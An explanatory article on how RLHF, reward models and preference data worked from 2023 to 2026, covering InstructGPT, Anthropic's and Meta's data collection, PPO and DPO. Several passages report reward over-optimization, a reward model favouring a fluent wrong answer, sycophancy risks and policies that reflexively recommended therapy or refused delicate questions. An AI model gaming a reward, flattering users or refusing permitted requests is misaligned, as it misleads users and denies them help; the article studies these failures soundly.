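# Reward models and the limits of preference learning: how RLHF practice changed from 2023 to 2026

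## How RLHF and reward models worked at the start of 2023

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn it into a usable assistant or agent.

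RLHF uses a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers fit it to human judgments about which of two answers is better, then train the language model to write answers that score well. In early 2023 this learned score was the main target of reinforcement learning for assistants. By late 2026 much of that training used programs that check answers, written criteria scored by other models, and imitation of specialist models, while preference training had a smaller role. These later methods mostly replace individual parts of the 2023 pipeline.

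### Why learn a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that rates each attempt. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) motivates its method with tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which nobody knows how to write a reward. A rough substitute often produces behavior that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Learning from demonstrations avoids this problem only when a person can perform the task. A person can't easily steer the joints of a simulated robot through a backflip, but can see at once which of two attempts looks more like one.

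Having people rate every attempt would have been too expensive, because the algorithms needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead asked people to compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward function to their choices, and trained the learning algorithm against that function. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robotics tasks, and about an hour was enough for new behaviors such as the backflip. The team chose comparisons because people found them easier to give than numerical scores in some domains, and comparisons worked just as well for learning the reward function.

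*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) brought the approach to large language models. The team criticized training a model to make each word of human-written summaries more probable, because this objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. It also trains the model to imitate the bad summaries in the dataset along with the good ones. The team instead collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained on those. People preferred the summaries from their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the human reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. Some of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about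 5%, though people still preferred the largest model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time.

### InstructGPT's three steps

OpenAI next applied the summarization pipeline to instructions of all kinds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company trained GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter text predictor, to produce the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. Most prompts came from customers trying early versions of the models through OpenAI's API, its paid interface for software developers. The contractors wrote the rest, because at first hardly anyone sent GPT-3 plain instructions.

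**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Contractors wrote the answers they would like to see, and the model learned to imitate them. Training used the same next-token prediction as before, on a small, carefully made dataset of about 13,000 prompts. Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, adds that developers usually exclude the user's words from the training loss so that the model learns how to respond and not how to ask. Ouyang and colleagues ran through the data 16 times. Judged by prediction error, the model was overfitting after one pass, but the longer training still raised human ratings.

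**Reward modeling.** Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of *K* answers yields *K*(*K* − 1)/2 preference pairs (6 for four answers, 36 for nine), each consisting of the prompt and two answers, with the better one marked. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfit within one pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs for a prompt in the same training batch solved this. The reward model had 6 billion parameters regardless of the size of the model it scored, because training one with 175 billion took much more compute and was sometimes unstable.

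**Reinforcement learning.** This stage used about 31,000 more customer prompts, without human labels. The model being trained, called the policy, wrote an answer to each prompt, and the reward model scored it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the policy toward higher scores.

Contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. The reward models predicted a contractor's choice about as accurately as another contractor would have. In a test that split the contractors into five groups, the models were right 72.4% of the time for contractors whose data they had seen and 69.6% of the time for a group they had not seen. The contractors' disagreement shows how noisy the labels were, and most comparisons were labeled by only one person. Rater agreement does not strictly limit a reward model's accuracy, however, because a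 model that predicts the majority view can do better than any single rater.

Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Contractors who had not contributed training data had similar preferences.

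The whole procedure took little computation compared with pretraining. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. OpenAI argued from this difference in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the models, that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had and can teach few new ones.

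### The Bradley-Terry model

People supply choices, and reinforcement learning needs numbers. The bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item *i* a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the chance that *i* wins against *j* at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so one writes $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and lets the network produce the score $r_i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

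$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

To fit the scores, take a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, and look for the network parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of the whole dataset is a product over pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns something to maximize into a loss to minimize. For one pair the loss is

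$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores two answers at 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $1/(1 + e^{-0.8})$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that the rater prefers the first answer. If the rater chose the first answer, the loss is $-\ln 0.69$, or about 0.37. If the rater chose the second, the loss is $-\ln 0.31$, or about 1.17. The strength of the correction to the score gap equals the probability the model had assigned to the rejected answer, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

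Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same probability and the same loss, because both depend only on the difference between the scores. Adding a constant to every score changes neither, and the constant can even differ between prompts, since both answers in a pair share a prompt. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning on its own, and developers fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with the contractors' demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues likened the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win and the absolute level is arbitrary.

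Reward models are easy to build. Developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, with a layer that outputs one number. They read this number at the end of the answer. They usually train for a single pass over the data, because reward models overfit quickly.

The formula assumes that all raters judge on one common scale and differ only by noise. Lambert describes it as a useful approximation that happened to work in early RLHF and remained in use. When raters want different things, the formula averages their preferences. If 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a detailed one, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4 in favor of the short answer. The gap would be the same if everyone mildly preferred brevity. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming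 that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious.

### The training objective and PPO

With a reward model in hand, the policy $\pi$ is trained to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's own answers to prompts from the dataset $D$. The right-hand term subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model that training started from. The distance between the two models is measured by KL divergence, which is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. It is zero when both models give every answer the same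 probability.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the policy's answers, which might otherwise all become the same kind. It also keeps them close to the answers the reward model was trained on, the only region where there is reason to trust its scores. Beyond that region, the policy over-optimizes, and the score keeps rising after the answers stop improving. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. InstructGPT used 0.02, so an answer whose log-probability was 50 higher than under the reference model lost one point of reward.

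RLHF had made Ouyang and colleagues' models worse on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a side effect they called an alignment tax. To counter this, they added a third term to the objective, ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data, which removed much of the decline. Raising $\beta$ worked less well, since it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the test results.

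PPO trains the policy to maximize reward. In each round of InstructGPT's training, the current policy generated one answer to each of 512 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Over the full run the policy generated 256,000 answers, about eight per prompt. The reward model's score comes only at the end of an answer, which may be hundreds of tokens long, so PPO uses another network, the value function, to estimate at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO compares these estimates with the reward received to compute each token's advantage, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. The update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

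The difficulty is knowing how far to go. The samples came from the policy as it was before the update, and they are a poor guide to a policy that behaves very differently. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a simple limit. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $\hat{A}_t$ its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

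$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big).$$

InstructGPT set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. For a token with an old probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the new probability reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, it stops growing once the probability falls to 0.08. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped expressions, this cap applies only to changes that increase the objective. A change in the wrong direction still counts in full, so the update can undo it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a way to approximate a trust region, an explicit bound on how far the policy may move per step, without the heavier computation that earlier methods needed to enforce one.

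PPO's clipping limits how much the policy changes in a single update, but many small updates can still add up to a large drift. The KL penalty discourages this drift by penalizing the policy for how far it has moved in total from its starting point.

RLHF was cumbersome to run because it needed the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function at once, with the policy generating fresh text throughout. Much of the appeal of direct preference optimization (DPO) later in 2023 was that it simplified this setup by training on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

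### Best-of-N sampling

A reward model is useful even without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the parameters of either model. If the scores for a prompt are normally distributed, the best of 16 answers will on average score about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 256 about 2.8, so 16 times the computation raises the top score by about one standard deviation.

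Picking from N draws can multiply the probability of any answer by at most N, so the KL divergence from the original model cannot exceed $\ln N$, which is about 2.8 for 16 draws. Reinforcement learning has no built-in bound on this divergence.

The drawback is that the model must generate N answers for every user request. Developers can instead generate the answers once, in advance, and fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring ones. Both versions are also called rejection sampling.

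### Anthropic's weekly updates

A reward model is trained on raters' comparisons of answers from whatever language model was available at the time. Training against that reward model then produces a policy whose answers score higher than nearly all of those in the dataset, so the reward model has seen few examples like them. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) addressed this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers, then training the reward model and policy again.

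Their raters, mostly freelancers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, held open-ended conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task they tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and picked the more harmful of each pair. The starting model had learned through context distillation to behave as if a set of example dialogues preceded every conversation. This replaced SFT on human-written demonstrations.

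The helpfulness comparisons came in three batches:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-N, usually with N = 16 | 52,000 | 70% |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

Another 44,000 comparisons, nearly all on the starting model, covered harmful replies. Each week the team added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on all of them, trained new policies against those reward models, and gave the policies to the raters. They kept several versions in use at once because RLHF narrows the range of a model's answers, and a single version would have produced repetitive data. The falling accuracy in the table is consistent with the aim of improving the replies, because differences between better replies are harder to judge.

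Bai and colleagues tested whether the fresh data itself helped, rather than just the larger amount of data. They trained two policies with identical settings, one on the 44,000 comparisons from the starting model and the other on an equally large dataset drawn equally from all three batches. Raters clearly preferred the second policy. The result is good evidence for collecting comparisons of outputs from better models, but it does not separate the effects of the weekly RLHF data and the best-of-N data, since the second policy's dataset contained both.

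The paper also reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, well below the figure for OpenAI's contractors. The team had vetted raters for writing ability but not for agreement. Even so, the reward model trained on helpfulness data was well calibrated on ordinary replies. When the gap between two replies' scores implied a 69% chance that raters would prefer one of them, they preferred it about 69% of the time. After heavy optimization, the reward model's predictions no longer matched people's ratings of the trained policies. The KL penalty did little to prevent this. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty came to less than a tenth of a point, and the team suspected they could have dropped it.

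Some errors came from the raters, who often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. In one test, the reward model strongly favored a fluent but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections over a reply that admitted not knowing. For a time, many of the policies also recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to the harmlessness data, in which raters had marked only the worse reply. A flat refusal was enough to score well, so the model had no examples of a good answer to a delicate question.

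### The recipe as practitioners understood it

OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT in November 2022 and wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small differences in data collection. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies. OpenAI then trained the model with PPO and repeated the process several times. It reported two weaknesses that trace back to the reward. There was "currently no source of truth" during reinforcement learning, so nothing checked whether a plausible answer was correct. The model was also wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

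OpenAI did not train all the models it sold the way the InstructGPT paper described, though many outsiders assumed it had. In a footnote to its January 2022 post, the company mentioned that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different training method". *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* recounts that its author spent months attributing the odd behavior of one of them, text-davinci-002, to RLHF before learning that the model had never had any. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on human demonstrations and on model answers that raters had given 7 out of 7, which was evidently good enough for a flagship product. OpenAI did train its successor, text-davinci-003, using PPO against a reward model, according to *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, a comparison by Scale, one of OpenAI's data suppliers.

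At the start of 2023, practitioners followed the recipe in the papers: SFT on demonstrations, a Bradley-Terry reward model, PPO with a KL penalty, and further rounds if they had the budget. Lambert, who worked on RLHF at the software company Hugging Face and later at the research institute Ai2, wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that he often repeated a rule of thumb for how much data this required: 10,000 high-quality instructions and 100,000 preferences. The figures match the published projects only loosely. InstructGPT had 13,000 demonstration prompts, and its 33,000 rankings contained at least 200,000 pairs. Anthropic had about 160,000 comparisons and no demonstrations, and the summarization project had 65,000 comparisons for a single task.

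By mid-2024 Lambert thought that the goals and main tools of these papers still held but that their details were out of date, especially the style and scale of their data. Preferences had been the harder of the rule's two requirements to meet from the start. Annotators compare answers from one particular model, and it was unclear how well those comparisons would work for training another. Lambert's team at Hugging Face had tried to reuse comparisons this way, under a small paid data contract, and failed.

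## Buying human preferences at scale: Llama 2 and the data contracts of 2023

Meta avoided the problem that had defeated Lambert's team at Hugging Face by paying for new comparisons every week as its model changed. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, a family of language models with up to 70 billion parameters that outside developers could download and adapt. The accompanying paper, *Llama 2* (2023), describes in unusual detail how a large company collected preferences. Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, more than eight times as many as Anthropic had used in 2022.

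### What the raters did

Many on the Llama 2 team at first expected written demonstrations to be the better investment, since a demonstration gives the model a target for every word. The team stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. When it checked 180 examples by hand, the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as those people had written, so Meta moved its annotation effort to preferences. Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3, later said he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preference data, according to Interconnects.

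For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt, read two answers and chose one. The answers came from two versions of the model, sampled at different temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is), which made the pairs more varied. Raters could not declare a tie, but they graded their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, describes two other scales: a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and Anthropic's eight-point scale, which had no middle. Anthropic trained only on which answer had won and discarded the strength of the preference, which Meta kept.

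Having the same person write the prompt and judge the answers keeps a conversation moving. It may also favor sycophancy, meaning answers that flatter users or agree with them, because the judge's own opinions are in the prompt. Lambert credits this concern to John Schulman, PPO's lead author, and lists it as an open question.

Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, with different instructions. For safety, raters wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. In 18% of the resulting pairs only the preferred answer was safe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% neither was. Meta excluded every pair in which a rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

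Candidates for the annotation work had to pass four tests. In one, they graded and ranked answers across 31 questions, and passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26. This screening, which Anthropic had not done, should make the labels more consistent, but partly because it selects people who share the team's standards.

### Separate reward models and a margin

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety to avoid teaching one model both standards from conflicting examples. For instance, a detailed answer to a dangerous question can be helpful but unsafe. Meta started both from checkpoints of the chat model, because a reward model with less knowledge than the chat model might give high scores to invented facts that it could not identify as false.

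The team also changed the Bradley-Terry loss to use the raters' grades. It subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap between the two scores:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r) - m\big).$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. Without a margin, the loss is 0.37 and the correction to the gap has a strength of 0.31. With a margin of 1, the loss rises to 0.80 and the correction to 0.55, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Meta tried a small and a large set of margins, shown here with the accuracy of the final reward models, each on its own type of data:

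| Rater's grade | Small margin | Large margin | Helpfulness model's accuracy | Safety model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | – | – | 63.2% | 64.5% |

In Meta's test, the margin raised the helpfulness model's average accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to about 63%. A large margin raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7% but slightly lowered it on the closest ones. It also pushed scores toward two extremes, which Meta said might cause difficulty for PPO because the algorithm can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed.

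A later Nvidia experiment, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), suggests a better way to use the same grades. It multiplied the ordinary loss by $m$ instead of putting $m$ inside the logarithm, which amounts to showing the model a strong preference two or three times. Once the model ranks a pair correctly by a wide gap, this loss has little further effect. For a gap of 3 and an $m$ of 3, the correction has a strength of 0.14, against 0.5 under Meta's version. On RewardBench, a public test for reward models, the plain loss and Meta's margin both scored 91.5%, and the multiplied loss scored 92.7%. When the team started from a model already trained on numerical ratings, the scores were 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%, respectively.

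### How accurate the reward models were

The overall accuracy of 63% is low compared with the 72% that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT, given that guessing would yield 50%. Much of the gap comes from how hard Meta's pairs were to tell apart, since a model has little to predict when the raters themselves saw almost no difference between two answers. Meta's helpfulness model was right 72.0% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, while GPT-4, asked simply to pick the better answer, reached only 58.6% on Meta's helpfulness data.

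Meta argued that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the policy. This is plausible, because a mistake between two nearly equal answers does little harm. But the share of pairs graded "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the batches, since the improved model more often produced two good answers. Later comparisons therefore tended to be individually less informative, even as Meta bought far more of them.

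Reward model accuracy kept rising with each batch of data and had not leveled off by the last one, and larger reward models did better than smaller ones on the same amount of data. In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, Lambert put the usual accuracy of reward models at 65–75% and attributed the limit to training data that pools the noisy judgments of many people.

### Why the comparisons had to keep up with the policy

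Like Anthropic, Meta faced the problem that each round of training made the old comparisons less useful for judging the new answers. If an early chat model often gives off-topic answers, for example, its reward model learns to score relevance. After a round of training, nearly all answers are relevant, and few of the old comparisons help the reward model tell a sound explanation from one with a subtle error.

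Meta addressed this by collecting new comparisons on the latest versions of Llama 2-Chat before each round of tuning. Practitioners call such data on-policy. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means data from the exact model about to be updated, but Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use it more loosely, for answers from the current family of models.

*Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly without new data, but reports no experiment that isolates the effect. Its comparison with public reward models is only indirect evidence. The reward model from Open Assistant, a volunteer project, was right on 67.7% of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 53.8% of Meta's, a drop of 14 points. Meta's own model dropped 9 points between the same two datasets, so harder pairs in Meta's data probably explain much of the fall. Unfamiliar answers may explain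 some of the rest, though the two models also differed in size and training. Anthropic's experiment with equal amounts of old and mixed data is more direct evidence for the value of fresh comparisons.

Meta supplemented its own preference data with older public comparison datasets from other models. It started with these datasets while it waited for its own data, then kept them because it saw no harm in them and hoped the variety would make the reward models harder to exploit.

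### Five rounds of rejection sampling and PPO

As the batches of preference data arrived, Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. The first four used only rejection sampling. The most recent 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta trained on the answer that the best available reward model scored highest. Meta also trained the smaller chat models on these selected answers, which gave them some of the large model's abilities without separate rejection sampling for each size.

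Meta trained each version up to the third only on answers written by the version before it, which made RLHF-V3 worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training set. It reports that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

For the last version, Meta ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampled model, which required combining the scores from two reward models into a single reward. Meta used the safety score if the prompt carried a safety tag or if the safety model scored the answer below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the helpfulness score otherwise. At that threshold, 89% of the answers the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of all unsafe answers. Meta then rescaled the scores to balance them against the KL penalty, whose coefficient was 0.01 for the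 two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones.

Running PPO took far less time than collecting the preference data. A step on the largest model took about 330 seconds and a run lasted 200 to 400 steps, or roughly 18 to 37 hours, while the 14 weekly batches of comparisons took over three months to collect.

Meta chose between candidate models in each round mostly by their scores from its newest reward models, and saved human evaluation for major versions. This is risky because the policy has been trained against scores of the same kind. As a check, Meta also scored the models with a separate reward model trained on public data, and saw no sign that its own scores were drifting away from human preferences. It suspected that the repeated updates helped prevent this. In the final human evaluation, on about 4,000 prompts, raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT in 36%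 of comparisons, preferred ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called 31.5% ties. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks.

### How a data contract works

Most AI developers buy comparisons from companies such as Scale AI, which recruit and manage the raters. Little about these deals is public, and the fullest description comes from one practitioner, Lambert, writing from his own experience as a buyer.

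A new team may first have to wait for access to good raters, because vendors have a limited supply and give priority to customers with large budgets or famous names. Buyers need to book raters for popular subjects, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead. The buyer and vendor then agree on instructions, which are long documents covering priorities and awkward cases.

In Lambert's example, a small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer uses the first weeks for calibration, inspecting each batch to find where raters have misunderstood the task and correcting the instructions. It throws out more of the early data than the later data. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

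The schedule is tight because the raters compare answers from the buyer's own model. A team needs working training and evaluation systems before the first batch arrives, or it can't tell the vendor what to change. Lambert describes inexperienced teams that reach the last weeks without any improvement and have to keep collecting comparisons of a model they no longer trust. He thinks that even at experienced companies, millions of dollars' worth of comparisons are probably never used to train a final model. Human-written demonstrations put a buyer under less time pressure because they don't depend on the current model's answers.

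Meta followed the same weekly schedule on a much larger scale. Its batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the fourteenth, as it hired more raters and they became faster. The last three batches supplied 45% of all the comparisons. Meta asked raters to start with simple prompts and gradually move to harder ones.

Lambert's estimates of what this cost are an informed outsider's guesses, and they have varied. Interconnects' *Llama 2* post, written at the release, gave about $25 million in its summary and a corrected figure of $8 million or more in the body. A year later, in a post on Llama 3.1, he wrote that Meta had likely spent $10–20 million or more on preference data, based on "the Llama 2 numbers and other rumors". At $8 million, each comparison would have cost about $5.60, so a $500,000 contract would buy roughly 90,000, close to the 100,000 in Lambert's rule of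 thumb.

### What outsiders can see in 2026

Meta released the weights of Llama 2-Chat but not its preference comparisons or reward models. According to the November 29, 2026 edition of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Leading labs still treat this data as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know how they divide the work between human and AI raters. Data vendors' default contract terms also often forbid buyers from publishing what they make with the data.

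The largest recent public substitutes come from Nvidia. HelpSteer2-Preference, from 2024, has 7,118 usable pairs of answers. Scale AI gave each pair to three to five raters, who picked the better answer and chose one of three strengths of preference, or marked both answers as invalid. Nvidia also published the instructions, under which raters were to put following the prompt first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to pick the shorter answer when everything else was equal.

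The release also shows how much data a careful buyer discards. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments for each pair. They dropped 10% of pairs because even those three disagreed widely, then another 22% because the average judgment was no preference. A standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, rose from 0.489 for the raw judgments to 0.878 after filtering. Removing disagreements is bound to raise agreement, so we can infer little about the raters from the increase. The remaining pairs are cleaner, but they no longer represent the questions on which people differ.

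*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) expanded the approach to 40,476 pairs, only about 3% of Meta's total in 2023. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. Nvidia required raters to have relevant degrees for science questions, work experience for programming, and fluency for the 13 languages other than English. Scale AI supplied the raters for general, science and programming tasks, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied those for the other languages.

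Scale AI's raters mostly called one answer "better", while Translated's judgments clustered around a tie. HelpSteer3 suggests that Scale AI may have trained its raters to be more decisive, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Neither explanation is fully convincing, because Scale AI's raters had also clustered around a tie in HelpSteer2-Preference, and the programming prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones. Whatever the cause, "much better" may not mean the same thing in data from two vendors, which is a problem for any loss function that uses the strength of a preference.

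The answers in HelpSteer3-Preference came from 17 models, none of them a Llama model, so the data is off-policy for Llama. Nvidia trained a reward model on the English portion and used it for reinforcement learning on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Llama's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which another language model judges the answers, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. Comparisons of other models' answers can therefore produce a large gain, at least as scored by an AI judge. Nvidia did not test whether fresh comparisons of Llama's own answers would have worked better. It also started from a model that Meta had already post-trained using unreleased preference data.

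## Training on preferences without a separate reward model, and with AI raters, 2023 and 2024

Few organizations could copy Meta's training of Llama 2, which required human comparisons probably worth millions of dollars and a system for running reinforcement learning on several large models at once. Two developments reduced these requirements. DPO, published in May 2023, replaces reinforcement learning with an ordinary loss function on preference pairs. AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model.

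### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual RLHF objective with its KL penalty. For a single prompt $x$, the policy should maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

If we could set the probability of every possible answer freely, the best choice would be

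$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To see why, solve this formula for $r$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The left-hand term does not depend on the policy $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

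The optimal policy therefore takes each answer's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0. If $\beta$ is 1, the optimal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 raises this to 88%, because a weaker penalty lets the policy move further from the reference model.

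Researchers knew this formula before DPO but could not easily use it, because the normalizer $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$, which nobody could compute, cancels. What remains is a prediction of the rater's choice that contains only the policy and the reference model. Let $h_\theta(x,y) = \log\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$ be an answer's log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. Fitting the prediction to the recorded choices, exactly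 as one fits a reward model, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x, y_c) - h_\theta(x, y_r)]\big).$$

Multiplied by $\beta$, the log-ratio acts as an implicit reward, so one network serves as both policy and reward model.

If $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one, the policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen answer and 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$, and $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.57, so the model predicts a 57% chance that the rater prefers the chosen answer. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, every prediction is 50%. Reaching 90% would take a difference of about 22 between the log-ratios. For two answers of 200 tokens each, this requires changing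 each token's probability by only about 5%.

The update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong choice. This weight is 0.43 in the example and shrinks as the margin grows. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so −5 and −8 give the same margin and the same loss as +2 and −1. Training can therefore lower the loss while making the chosen answer less likely than before. The lost probability goes to other answers, possibly ones that no rater has seen.

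### First results, and what DPO gives up

In the first experiments, DPO did at least as well as PPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above the human-written reference about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges who compared the two directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On single-turn dialogue, DPO roughly matched best-of-128 sampling.

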